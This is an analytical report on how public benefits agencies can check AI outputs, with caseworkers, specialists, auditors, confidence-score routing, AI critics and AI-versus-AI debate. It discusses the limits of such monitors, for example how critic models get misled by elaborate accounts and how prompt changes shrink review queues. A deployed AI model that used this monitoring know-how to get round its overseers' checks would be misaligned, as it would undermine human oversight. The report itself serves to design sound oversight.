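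If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the oversight works. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, which is quick and can reveal basic problems, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency should adopt the system only if the results suggest that it will improve decisions and that staff can perform the oversight expected of them. It should then keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

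The report would then go to the public or an elected body for approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's consent before using it. State and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them.

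Leaders who introduced a flawed system without evidence that staff could oversee it would not be allowed to blame the staff if it failed. Caseworkers would still be accountable, but only for what could reasonably be expected of them.

This would have changed some of the cases described earlier. Michigan would have had to test its fraud system before using it, and Nevada would have to show that referees notice wrong statutes in draft rulings, rather than rely on the referees' signatures.

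The proposal has drawbacks. The Los Angeles experiment needed 125 caseworkers and questions that specialists had verified, which a small county could not easily organise. The evidence also goes out of date, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes. City councillors also lack expertise. They can ask who tested the system and what happened when it was wrong, but may not notice that a trial gave staff no wrong answers to find.

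Defaulting to human decisions can also do harm if the humans decide worse than the algorithm. Swedish caseworkers' overrides made the selection of jobseekers match need less closely. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. That is true, but the agency should have to test those reforms too.

### What an individual reviewer is for

One reason to have a person look at a case is to catch errors. Another is that general rules cannot cover every situation, and Green accepts that staff need discretion to adapt them. For example, a caseworker who learns that an applicant missed an appointment because she was in hospital can take that into account without knowing anything about the algorithm.

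A person can also give reasons for a decision. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, cite the view that giving reasons is a moral act. Reasons also give the applicant something to contest. The 68-year-old could correct the $73 calculation at once if the caseworker mentioned that it assumed an age under 60. The caseworker must understand the calculation well enough to name that assumption, so an expertise gap weakens this benefit too.

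Finally, people need someone to appeal to. Green warns that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know about the right or be able to wait. This is a reason to check decisions before they take effect, but appeals can still help the people who use them.

Having many reviewers also protects the institution. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the idea that officials with different moral views correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. If they all defer to one system, the institution loses some of that variety.

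These are good reasons to keep a caseworker in contact with the applicant, but they do not show that the caseworker can check a risk score. An agency should not count a conversation with the applicant as proof that the caseworker can do so.

### Who is responsible for an error nobody could see?

Schmitz and Bryson propose three rules for AI in public bodies:

1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
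2. Ensure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Use AI only where it does not undermine the body's legitimacy or its long-term stability.

The second rule supports the first. They argue that it is not legitimate to credit or blame people for outputs that "a human cannot themselves verify as correct or wrong", at least within a range of certainty set in advance. Someone who is blamed without having had real control is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

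People do not need to understand how a model works internally to check its output. If a system highlights where two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it is right. Schmitz and Bryson think this kind of check is always possible in a bureaucracy that works from laws people can read and produces results people can read.

This is too optimistic. A German asylum official can read the word "Levantine" without being able to tell whether an applicant speaks a Levantine dialect. A 30% risk of long-term unemployment is also easy to read, but nobody can verify it for one person at the time of the assessment. The "range of certainty" is a partial answer. A statistician who has tested the scores on thousands of past cases can vouch for their general accuracy, and the managers who adopt the system on that evidence can fairly answer for the choice. The caseworker can answer for the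 facts that went into the score and for how they used the score.

The same approach divides responsibility for the $73 calculation. If the caseworker had learned about the medical deduction and had the date of birth on file, missing the error was at least partly their fault. If the agency had never taught them the rule and gave them no specialist to ask, most of the fault lies with the managers who assigned them to check the calculation. Michigan does not make this distinction and holds the eligibility specialist responsible for every decision.

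A caseworker who knows they cannot judge a medical finding but signs a statement that they verified it is responsible for that false statement. But if the form has no box for "I could not check this" and the case cannot go forward without a signature, the people who designed the form share the blame.

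## Which aids help a reviewer check work outside their expertise?

An agency cannot train every caseworker in benefit law, medicine and statistics, but it can display an aid beside an AI-generated assessment, such as an explanation, a passage from the policy manual, a confidence score or a second AI system's objections. A good aid helps staff tell wrong results from right ones. Some aids only make staff more trusting or more suspicious of every result, which can look like an improvement if the agency measures the wrong thing.

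### What a good aid changes

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying reviewers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements based on imperfect evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives examples such as judging whether a faint stimulus was present or whether a defendant is guilty. A reviewer is trying to detect errors in the system's output.

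| | Reviewer rejects the result | Reviewer accepts the result |
|---|---|---|
| The result is wrong | Hit | Miss (over-reliance) |
| The result is right | False alarm (under-reliance) | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong results that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right results that they reject. Together they give two quantities. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer separates wrong results from right ones. Response bias measures how readily they reject a result, whether or not it is wrong. The usual formula for sensitivity is:

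*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong results at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero.

Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong. The invented figures below show how two aids can catch the same number of errors but differ greatly in value.

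| | Wrong results rejected (of 100) | Right results rejected (of 900) | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 40 | 180 | 0.59 |
| A warning that the system makes mistakes | 60 | 333 | 0.59 |
| The document that settles the question | 60 | 90 | 1.53 |

The warning made the caseworker reject 153 more correct results and left them no better at telling correct results from incorrect ones. An agency that counted only the errors caught would miss this and conclude that the warning worked as well as the document.

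The Los Angeles caseworkers' results give a rough idea of how much a good aid could help. With a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, they would answer about 71% of the medium questions correctly. An aid that persuaded them to accept every suggestion would raise this to 85%, and one that let them recognise every wrong suggestion and answer those questions themselves would raise it to about 93%.

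Staff satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measurements. The adjudicators in the trial by Magesh and colleagues all called their tool useful, although it did not clearly improve their work. The public is easily reassured too. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites strong evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and notes that even a purely symbolic role can have this effect.

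Reviewers may also have to look for unfair results. Langer and colleagues point out that this requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a reviewer was right to reject a result or raised a false alarm.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, whether or not it describes how the system reached that answer. They reviewed 29 comparisons from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and an explanation, to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

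| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Comparisons | Did people and AI together beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | In 3, but they also did so with confidence scores and no explanation |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and similar tasks, which have clearer answers than most casework.

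In the maze study, a person has to say whether a maze has a route to the exit, which normally means searching it. If the AI answers "yes" and draws the route, the person can verify the answer just by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. They can reject a bad route in seconds and search only the mazes where the AI failed, so even an AI that is less accurate than the person could help.

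This check works in only one direction. If a route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Benefit rules often have the same structure. Suppose an AI says the SNAP restriction on students does not exclude a client, because she cares for a three-year-old. A caseworker can verify this with one line of policy and the child's date of birth. If the AI says the restriction does exclude her, the caseworker has to rule out every exemption. A short explanation is therefore likely to be more useful for checking approvals of this kind than denials.

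Most of the explanations in the 24 other comparisons showed which facts or words had most influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom help. A system can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, such as calling a film review positive because it praises the special effects, even though the critic goes on to call the film terrible. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. A person who notices the bad reason may wrongly reject the answer, and even if they don't, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

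An explanation also cannot give reviewers all the knowledge they need to check an answer. Someone who does not know that walls block the way cannot check a route through a maze. Fok and Weld draw on older research on groups, which found that a member with the correct answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise that it is correct. Almost any caseworker could check the age behind the 68-year-old's $73 benefit, but few could check an explanation of why a scan shows a disability.

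In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested LLM explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A layperson can use both of these cues. Noticing a contradiction, for example, requires no knowledge of the subject.

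### The Swedish list of factors

The Swedish Public Employment Service gave its caseworkers an explanation of the less useful kind. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how the service explained its decisions, they saw the system's recommendation with a ranked list of ten factors. Jobseekers who got a place on the programme received a letter naming four factors, for example "your unemployment duration, your unemployment history, your city of residence, and working time".

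The list didn't show whether a factor had raised or lowered the person's estimated chance of getting a job, or by how much. One caseworker interviewed for an earlier evaluation said that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

The way the service produced the list made it still harder to interpret. A neural network estimated the person's chance of finding work within six months. A separate rule then combined that estimate with the length of unemployment and sorted people into "too near" the job market, "suitable" for the programme or "too far away". The letters always listed length of unemployment first, regardless of its effect in the particular case. The service ranked the other factors with LIME, a method that builds a much simpler model to roughly imitate the network for similar people, then measures which factors matter in the simpler model. LIME can give different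 explanations for the same prediction.

*Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding a job. The system rates this person "too near" the job market to need the programme. If the person's age lowered the estimate, it counted against that rating, but it can still appear among the reasons for it. A caseworker might then invent an explanation in which being 50 makes it easier to find work.

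In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) studied the same system and argue that people have less reason to trust a system with approximate explanations than one whose logic they can follow. That is true, but even a perfectly accurate list of factors would not let a caseworker verify a prediction about the next six months. At most, the caseworker could use it to decide which facts to check. If education ranked high and the register lacked the jobseeker's new diploma, the caseworker would know that the omission had probably affected the prediction.

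A letter from another Swedish agency, the Social Insurance Agency, is an example of a checkable explanation. The agency told a person that half disability compensation requires work capacity to be reduced by at least half. It said they had worked 24 hours a week, more than half-time, for over three months, so they could receive at most quarter compensation. The person could dispute the hours or argue that the agency had overlooked something about their capacity. A caseworker could also check the hours and the rule.

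*Too Far Away from the Job Market* recommends dropping the list and telling people plainly that the service sets the cutoffs. It also suggests letting them ask what would happen if, for example, they moved to Stockholm. This could help caseworkers see how the system behaves, but an answer from the same model would not show that the model is right. The study describes the system introduced in 2020, and the service has since replaced its algorithm.

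### Quoting the policy

When a chatbot quotes the policy behind its answer, a caseworker can compare the answer with the rule instead of having to decide whether the answer sounds right. Making that comparison takes much less expertise.

The chatbot that Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles draws its answers from a fixed set of approved documents. An LLM writes the summary, but software copies the supporting passage from the source and links to the original page. The citations "are not touched by the LLM", a project member says in Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025). This matters because an LLM that writes its own quotations can invent them, as the false references in the Deloitte report showed.

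A genuine quotation can still come from the wrong source, such as another state's manual or last year's rules. Caseworkers in the pilot asked Nava for a visible "last updated" date on every answer. SNAP deductions and income limits change each October, so a date would help caseworkers catch some errors they would otherwise miss. It would not help if a page with a recent date still had an old figure.

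An exception that the chatbot leaves out is harder to notice. Gosciak and colleagues include a question about whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for the older client in the example, but no for a younger adult without a disability. If a chatbot correctly quotes a line saying that medical transport is deductible, a caseworker could read it carefully and still give the younger client the wrong answer. The quotation needs to include the conditions on who can use the deduction, or at least show that conditions exist.

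When Nava divided its documents into long passages, staff had trouble finding the relevant part while on the phone with a client. Shorter passages, each a full paragraph or list, made better citations, but the chatbot's answers got worse. The best passage for the LLM may therefore not be the best one to show a caseworker. An agency could retrieve a long passage for the model and highlight the two or three sentences the caseworker needs, as long as the highlighting does not lead the caseworker to miss an exception.

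Citations may also reassure people who don't read them. In the experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. An unopened citation can therefore increase over-reliance, so an agency should record how often staff open sources as well as whether the chatbot provides them.

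Gosciak and colleagues consider quoted policy promising because caseworkers can use it to find the right answer themselves, but they note that this takes time and motivation. In March 2026 they announced a follow-up experiment on whether citations make caseworkers more accurate, but its results do not appear to be public yet. For now, the case for quoted policy rests on the reasoning that caseworkers can check an answer against it, and on experiments that tested other people on other questions.

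### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score appeals to agencies because a caseworker can use it without knowing the subject, accepting results with high scores and looking up the rest. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning about nine in ten results marked "90% confident" are right. Berman and colleagues stress that a system can perform well overall and still be badly calibrated, giving high scores to its mistakes. An agency can check calibration by comparing scores with correct answers on its own cases, but a caseworker cannot judge it from the screen.

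Experimental results are mixed. In the three comparisons in Fok and Weld's review where explanations seemed to help without enabling verification, people working with AI also outperformed either alone when they were given only confidence scores. But Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores, and of training overseers, as inconsistent. Gosciak and colleagues note that scores may not improve accuracy when people and LLMs make similar mistakes. For example, if a caseworker and a model both overlook the medical deduction, a confidence score of 95% will make the caseworker more certain of the wrong benefit amount.

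A precise number can also lead a reviewer to form an opinion too early. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (2026) examines software that estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. A figure such as "AI content: 87%" looks authoritative even to teachers who know that such software makes mistakes, and it may shape their judgement before they have read the essay properly. A file marked "87% risk of payment error" could influence a caseworker in much the same way.

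Another option is to show several possible answers instead of one answer with a score. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they had to choose from a set proposed by the system. A short list could remind a caseworker of a rule they had forgotten. But if the right answer is missing, a caseworker restricted to the list cannot choose it.

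Warnings are even cheaper to provide. As its title indicates, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that a warning made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias, which is useful against over-reliance. However, Gosciak and colleagues report limited evidence that warnings work, and caution that they may also reduce trust in accurate suggestions. The caseworkers in their study already rejected many correct suggestions on hard questions, so a general warning could easily do more harm than good there.

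A specific warning is more likely to help than a general one. A caseworker who reads "This tool often misses the medical deduction for people aged 60 or over" knows which cases to check and what to look for. "This tool may make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to check. The agency can write a specific warning only if it has tested the tool and knows where it fails.

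### Answering before seeing the AI's result

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make staff think before they can rely on the system, for example by asking for their own answer first. Fok and Weld note that people who see the AI's explanation before forming a view can become anchored to it. They say cognitive forcing can improve accuracy, but people work more slowly, make more effort and like the system less.

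In the most recent experiment on a related design, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

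The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity. But all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence before deciding that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as the people with no help. They spent 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who only saw a recommendation.

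In this experiment a "hit" meant finding a real theme, not catching an AI error, so the results do not directly measure oversight. But they show that a tool can change the kind of mistakes people make while accuracy stays the same. If a fraud tool had this effect, staff would accuse more people, both guilty and innocent, and an accuracy figure might not reveal it. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were better at judging themes but no less prone to the shift. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is only weak evidence about professionals.

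Asking caseworkers to answer first may also help because a disagreement with the AI can mark a case for a closer look. How useful the disagreement is depends on what the caseworker knows. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, each question has four possible answers, and the caseworker and the AI make mistakes independently. The table uses the Los Angeles caseworkers' unaided accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

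| Caseworker's own accuracy | Chance that the AI is wrong if they agree | Chance that the AI is wrong if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2% | 39% |
| 54% | 5% | 25% |
| 22% | 17% | 14% |

On easy questions, disagreement between the caseworker and the AI is a strong sign that someone should look up the rule. On hard questions, neither agreement nor disagreement is much help, because the caseworker is practically guessing. Answering first can therefore keep staff from abandoning what they already know for a persuasive wrong suggestion, but it cannot make up for knowledge they lack. Real errors are probably not independent, which would make agreement less reassuring than it appears in the table.

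### Rules as code

For calculations, an agency can replace much of the guesswork with a program that follows written rules and prints each step. Staff can then check separately whether the program chose the right rules and whether it did the sums correctly, which they can't do from a single benefit figure. Specialists can test the sums once for everyone, so the caseworker can concentrate on whether the facts are right and whether the rules fit the person.

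The calculator should list the rules it did not apply and the reason for each, as well as the steps it carried out. A list of steps alone would not show that the medical deduction is missing from the $73 benefit, because the program never reached that step. A caseworker can check an entry such as "medical deduction: not applied, applicant under 60" against the date of birth, without having to think of the missing deduction themselves.

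A calculator cannot find income that nobody entered, and someone still has to decide whether a particular taxi ride was a medical cost. The people who write the program can also misread the law, as happened when Michigan averaged income. But a specialist can find a mistake in a written rule and correct it once for every case. An LLM that answers each question afresh may apply the same rule correctly in one case and incorrectly in another.

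Agencies would like LLMs to help write these programs, since turning hundreds of pages of policy into code is slow. Researchers at Georgetown University tried this with SNAP and Medicaid rules in experiments published in 2025. They concluded that LLMs could support the work, but complex rules still needed outside knowledge and repeated human checking. Specialists then review the program instead of individual cases, so each hour of their time protects many more people.

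Experience with LLMs that answer policy questions directly also supports showing reviewers the rule. Nava tested a model that looked up programme rules and generated its own answers, but accuracy varied so much that the team had it summarise the policy it found instead. On *Public Benefits Bench*, the SNAP test described earlier, the best model in October 2026 fell well short of a perfect score. An LLM that gathers the facts and passes them to a tested calculator would have fewer steps to get wrong.

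Written rules can also help people check decisions after an agency has made them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares CalFresh notices with the eligibility rules in California's manual. Counties must send applicants a notice giving the legal basis for a decision, which is often the only justification anyone outside the agency can see. Software could flag a notice whose stated reason does not support a denial. A notice based on the wrong date of birth might still pass, because its reasoning would be consistent with the facts it gives.

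### AI critics and debate

An agency can also use one AI system to look for mistakes in another's work. The second system might compare a draft ruling with the case file and report that the dismissal date is wrong. If it cites the right page, the caseworker can check the objection without having found the error themselves. But they would still need legal expertise to check an objection such as "the legal analysis is weak".

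Critics have their own rates of catching mistakes and of flagging correct work as wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs as reviewers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant to meet several requirements, and the reviewer saw customer reviews that revealed any mistake. One task asked for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The wrong recommendation was too expensive, and one customer review complained about an $80 meal.

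The LLMs caught at least 99% of the mistakes on average, and usually identified the requirement the restaurant failed. But some also rejected many correct recommendations, especially when the assistant added a detailed account of its supposed checks. For the model most prone to this, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% as these accounts became more elaborate.

Suppose this model reviewed 100 drafts, 10 of them wrong, and caught every error. At a false alarm rate of 58%, it would flag 62 drafts, and about one in six of those would be wrong. At 96%, it would flag 96 drafts, and a flagged draft would be hardly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. A manager told only that the model "catches every error" would not know this.

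The way the evidence was presented caused part of the problem. In one version of the test, the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, and this difficulty was cited in about 60% of the false alarms. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms sharply but did not eliminate them. A casework summary would have the same flaw if it listed every pay stub in a household without saying whose each one was. The longer accounts barely affected two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, were more easily misled. This matters to agencies that choose open-weight models to keep case files on their own computers. Every error in the test was visible in the evidence, so the results do not show how well any of the models would detect an omitted document.

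In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. Each can win by exposing the other's mistakes, which may help the judge decide a question they could not answer alone. In an experiment that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, two LLMs debated questions about a text that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the text, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

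Judges in the same experiment gave more accurate answers when the debaters were more persuasive. This is some reason to doubt Levy's view that a novice who watches two experts argue will simply side with the better debater. The verified quotations probably mattered, because they gave the judges facts that neither debater could make up.

Other ways of presenting arguments have worked less well. In one comparison that Fok and Weld reviewed, people given written arguments about a long document did not do better than both the AI and people working alone. In another, people who could ask an AI system questions did better than both. A caseworker may likewise learn more by asking "Which rule says that?" than by reading two written arguments.

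No published experiment appears to have tested debate on benefit cases, which could differ from reading tests in important ways. The answer to a reading question is in the text, but eligibility can depend on a fact missing from the file. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same exception, so neither would raise it. And a debate that takes ten minutes to read would be hard to fit into a 20-minute case.

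A forum post, *Can we trust the judge?*, proposes using signal detection theory to model the human judges in such debates, since they may make systematic errors. An agency could do this with old cases for which specialists have established the correct outcome. Some should contain an error that both debaters are likely to miss, and others should contain no error. Caseworkers would judge some cases with the debate and similar ones with only the file and the manual. The agency could then see whether debate raised the hit rate without also raising the false alarm rate, and whether looking up the rule would have worked just as well.

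## How should an agency divide checking among caseworkers, specialists and auditors?

Quoted policy and similar aids help caseworkers check the parts of an assessment that they can follow, but someone else has to check the rest. An agency should not rely on caseworkers to notice when they need help. The Los Angeles caseworkers judged their chatbot's accuracy poorly, and neither experience nor confidence predicted who judged it better. An agency therefore has good reason to decide in advance which results a caseworker may clear alone and which must go to a specialist.

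Staff may be good at checking one part of a case and poor at another. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that makes a recommendation on each legal requirement for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. People using the tool caught most of its wrong recommendations. On most requirements they did at least as well as the tool alone, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers would have done better by copying every suggestion. An agency can find out which pattern applies to its own staff by testing them on old cases before it adopts a system, as Magesh and colleagues did with adjudicators in Colorado.

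### Who checks what

An agency could set up the division in four steps:

1. Decide whether to use the system for the task at all.
2. Split the output into parts, and give each part to someone with the evidence and knowledge to check it.
3. Write down what sends a case to a specialist, such as a denial that rests on a medical finding.
4. Have auditors re-examine a random sample of decided cases, including those that caseworkers cleared alone, and change the division if the results call for it.

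| Who | What they check | Example | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Facts and context | The applicant's date of birth, or a job that starts on Monday | Whether medical records show a disability |
| Specialist | Rules and professional judgements | Whether a taxi to a clinic counts as a medical cost | Whether the file lacks a fact that nobody reported |
| Auditor | Error rates across many cases | Whether three in ten jobseekers with a 30% risk score are still out of work a year later | Whether one particular jobseeker will find work |

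Specialists still need the caseworker's knowledge of the person. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) tested Medguard, which checks patients' records for unsafe prescriptions, and had experts review 277 cases. According to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*, Medguard detected all the known prescribing problems, but it both found every relevant problem and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about the patient's circumstances, not medical knowledge. A specialist who sees only the file may have the same weakness, so the caseworker should pass on what they know about the person along with the question.

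At the first step, the agency may decide not to use the system. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, argues that the most effective way to limit harm is to avoid algorithms where they are unsuitable. It describes AI as poorly suited to judging whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive the government. Green would also require the agency to justify the system before using it.

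The table suggests that an agency should not use a system for decisions unless a specialist or an auditor could tell its right results from its wrong ones. The German asylum office's dialect software may fail this minimum test, because the office often has no other proof of where people come from. The software could pass if the office tested it on enough recordings of people whose origins the office knew.

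### Caddy

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, has tried a division of this kind. Trainee advisers used to send difficult questions to a supervisor by chat, but demand grew and experienced supervisors were scarce. A local branch in Greater Manchester built Caddy, an LLM-based tool that drafts the answers. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how it worked in the pilot:

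1. An adviser asks Caddy about a client's problem.
2. Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments.
4. The adviser receives the approved answer and explains it to the client.

The supervisor knows more about the rules than the adviser, who knows the client. An adviser who asks the wrong question can get an answer that is correct but does not fit the client, and vague questions led to poorer drafts. Caddy's two sources also did not cover some specialised welfare and debt problems.

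i.AI helped to develop the tool and ran a randomised trial. Its summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. Answers took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check, compared with ten minutes before. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from over 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

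These results show that a supervisor can check every answer without making the service slow. They are weaker evidence about accuracy. The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Law School treats it as the share that were correct. If 75 of every 100 drafts were correct, and supervisors approved all of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, the approval rate would be 80%, but one in 16 approved answers would be wrong. The figures on confidence and resolved problems come only from advisers' own reports.

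At an event described in *Building Caddy* (Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, 2025), someone asked whether the supervisor's check was unnecessary and the money better spent on training. Stuart Pearson, who presented the Caddy tool, called the check a crucial safeguard but said the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves because they had to wait for supervisors. The team considered letting experienced advisers do this and building a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review.

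The bank seems the better idea, since a specialist would check each answer once and many advisers could use it. Each answer would need an expiry date, because benefit rules change, and a statement of whom it covers. Experience is a weaker basis for letting people approve answers, given the Los Angeles results. Citizens Advice could instead let advisers approve answers to the kinds of question on which they had caught planted mistakes. Immigration advice would need separate treatment because, according to SCVO, Caddy meets the accreditation rules only if a supervisor validates each answer.

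By September 2026, more than 40 Citizens Advice offices used Caddy, and over 70 others were on the waiting list. *Building better frontline services* now says the tool sends answers for human checks "when needed". That could save supervisors a lot of time, but i.AI does not explain there how Caddy identifies which answers need checking.

### Sending uncertain cases to specialists

An agency could run each case through several models, or several versions of the same model, and send it to a specialist if the answers differ. It could also send a case to a specialist if the model's score for its own answer is low. *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (Yorke, 2026) provides figures on both methods.

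Yorke had the LLM GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. Yorke tested eight versions of the set-up, which varied details such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning. All eight were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but they did not all give the same topic for 24.3% of the questions.

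| | Questions | Default version matched the human label |
|---|---|---|
| All eight versions agreed | 908 | 717 (79%) |
| At least one version differed | 291 | About 118 (roughly 40%) |

Disagreement among the versions was therefore a useful warning. But people who reviewed only the 291 disputed questions would have missed 191 of the default version's mismatches with the human coders, more than half of the total, because all eight versions gave the same label on those questions.

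Results were much worse on some topics. On public lands, the eight versions gave 480 labels to 60 questions, and only 40 matched the human coders' labels. All eight versions agreed on about half of the questions, so they must have agreed on a label that differed from the human one for at least 25 of those roughly 30 questions. The same problem would arise if a benefits tool overlooked the medical deduction for every older applicant. Several versions could all produce $73 for the 68-year-old, and because they agreed, the case would never reach a specialist.

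A label that differs from the human coders' choice can also be reasonable. When one MP asked about a women's refuge in financial trouble, the coders filed the question under law and crime, while three versions of the model filed it under social welfare. Some of the 191 mismatches may be equally debatable, but they can't be identified from agreement among versions of one model.

The score rule's results depended heavily on the prompt. Yorke tested a rule that would flag any answer with a score below 0.99. It flagged 36% of the default version's answers, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the full set. An agency with 1,000 cases a week that switched to this prompt would go from 360 reviews to 9, and a manager might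 easily mistake the shorter queue for an improvement, although the model had not become more accurate.

Yorke cautions that the score may come from a point in the text before the final answer, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. An agency that buys a finished product may not know how the vendor calculates the score, so after every update it should check how many cases the rule sends to specialists and whether those cases include known errors.

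It helps to combine signals that fail in different ways. In the design that performed best in Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP reviews, staff first check discrepancies flagged by an AI system, starting with the riskiest cases, and then review unflagged cases in order of risk. The risk scores can prompt questions about unreported income, which the flags cannot detect.

### When a second reviewer helps

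A second reviewer can share the first one's mistakes, just as a second model can. Suppose two reviewers each miss 80% of the errors in AI-generated assessments. If their misses are independent, both would miss 64% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8), so together they would catch 36% instead of the 20% that either would catch alone.

If both have the same gap in their knowledge, they miss the same errors and still overlook 80%. Two caseworkers who have never heard of the medical deduction could both approve the $73 benefit, and the second signature would only make the wrong amount look more reliable. Real pairs probably fall between these figures.

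A second reviewer with different knowledge is more useful than another member of the same team. If a caseworker missed 80% of errors and a specialist independently missed 20%, together they would miss 16%. The specialist should reach a view before seeing the caseworker's, or the checks may not be independent.

### What a random sample can find

Random sampling can find errors that neither the models nor the caseworkers noticed, because it does not depend on anyone being suspicious. If 5% of cases are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is:

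1 − 0.95^*n*

With 59 cases, this is just over 95%. An agency of almost any size could examine that many. The total caseload hardly affects the calculation unless the caseload is very small.

Rarer errors require a larger sample. If 1% of cases are wrong, a sample of 59 has only a 45% chance of including an error, and the agency would need 299 cases to reach 95%. Measuring the error rate takes many more cases than finding one error. An agency needs roughly 450 cases to estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points.

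The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who misses half of them has only a 78% chance of finding one in the 59 cases. Rereading the file won't reveal unreported income, so SNAP auditors interview households again.

A general sample may contain too few people from a small group. If one applicant in ten is over 60, a sample of 59 will include about six of them, too few to reveal most problems with the medical deduction. The agency can draw a separate sample from each group that matters, as Yorke did by taking 60 questions from nearly every topic. The agency should also sample denials separately, as SNAP does.

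### Time, authority and staff

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, set out what an agency would need to make such checks meaningful. Their recommendations draw on earlier research, litigation, and a workshop with benefit recipients, officials and experts. They acknowledge that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice, so their proposals are untested.

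They want staff numbers and review time to grow with the number of automated results, and warn against rewarding speed. A caseworker who must clear 60 results in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. According to Chohlas-Wood, one state estimated that a fairly broad review of a SNAP case takes about that long, so this caseworker would have no time left to consult a specialist.

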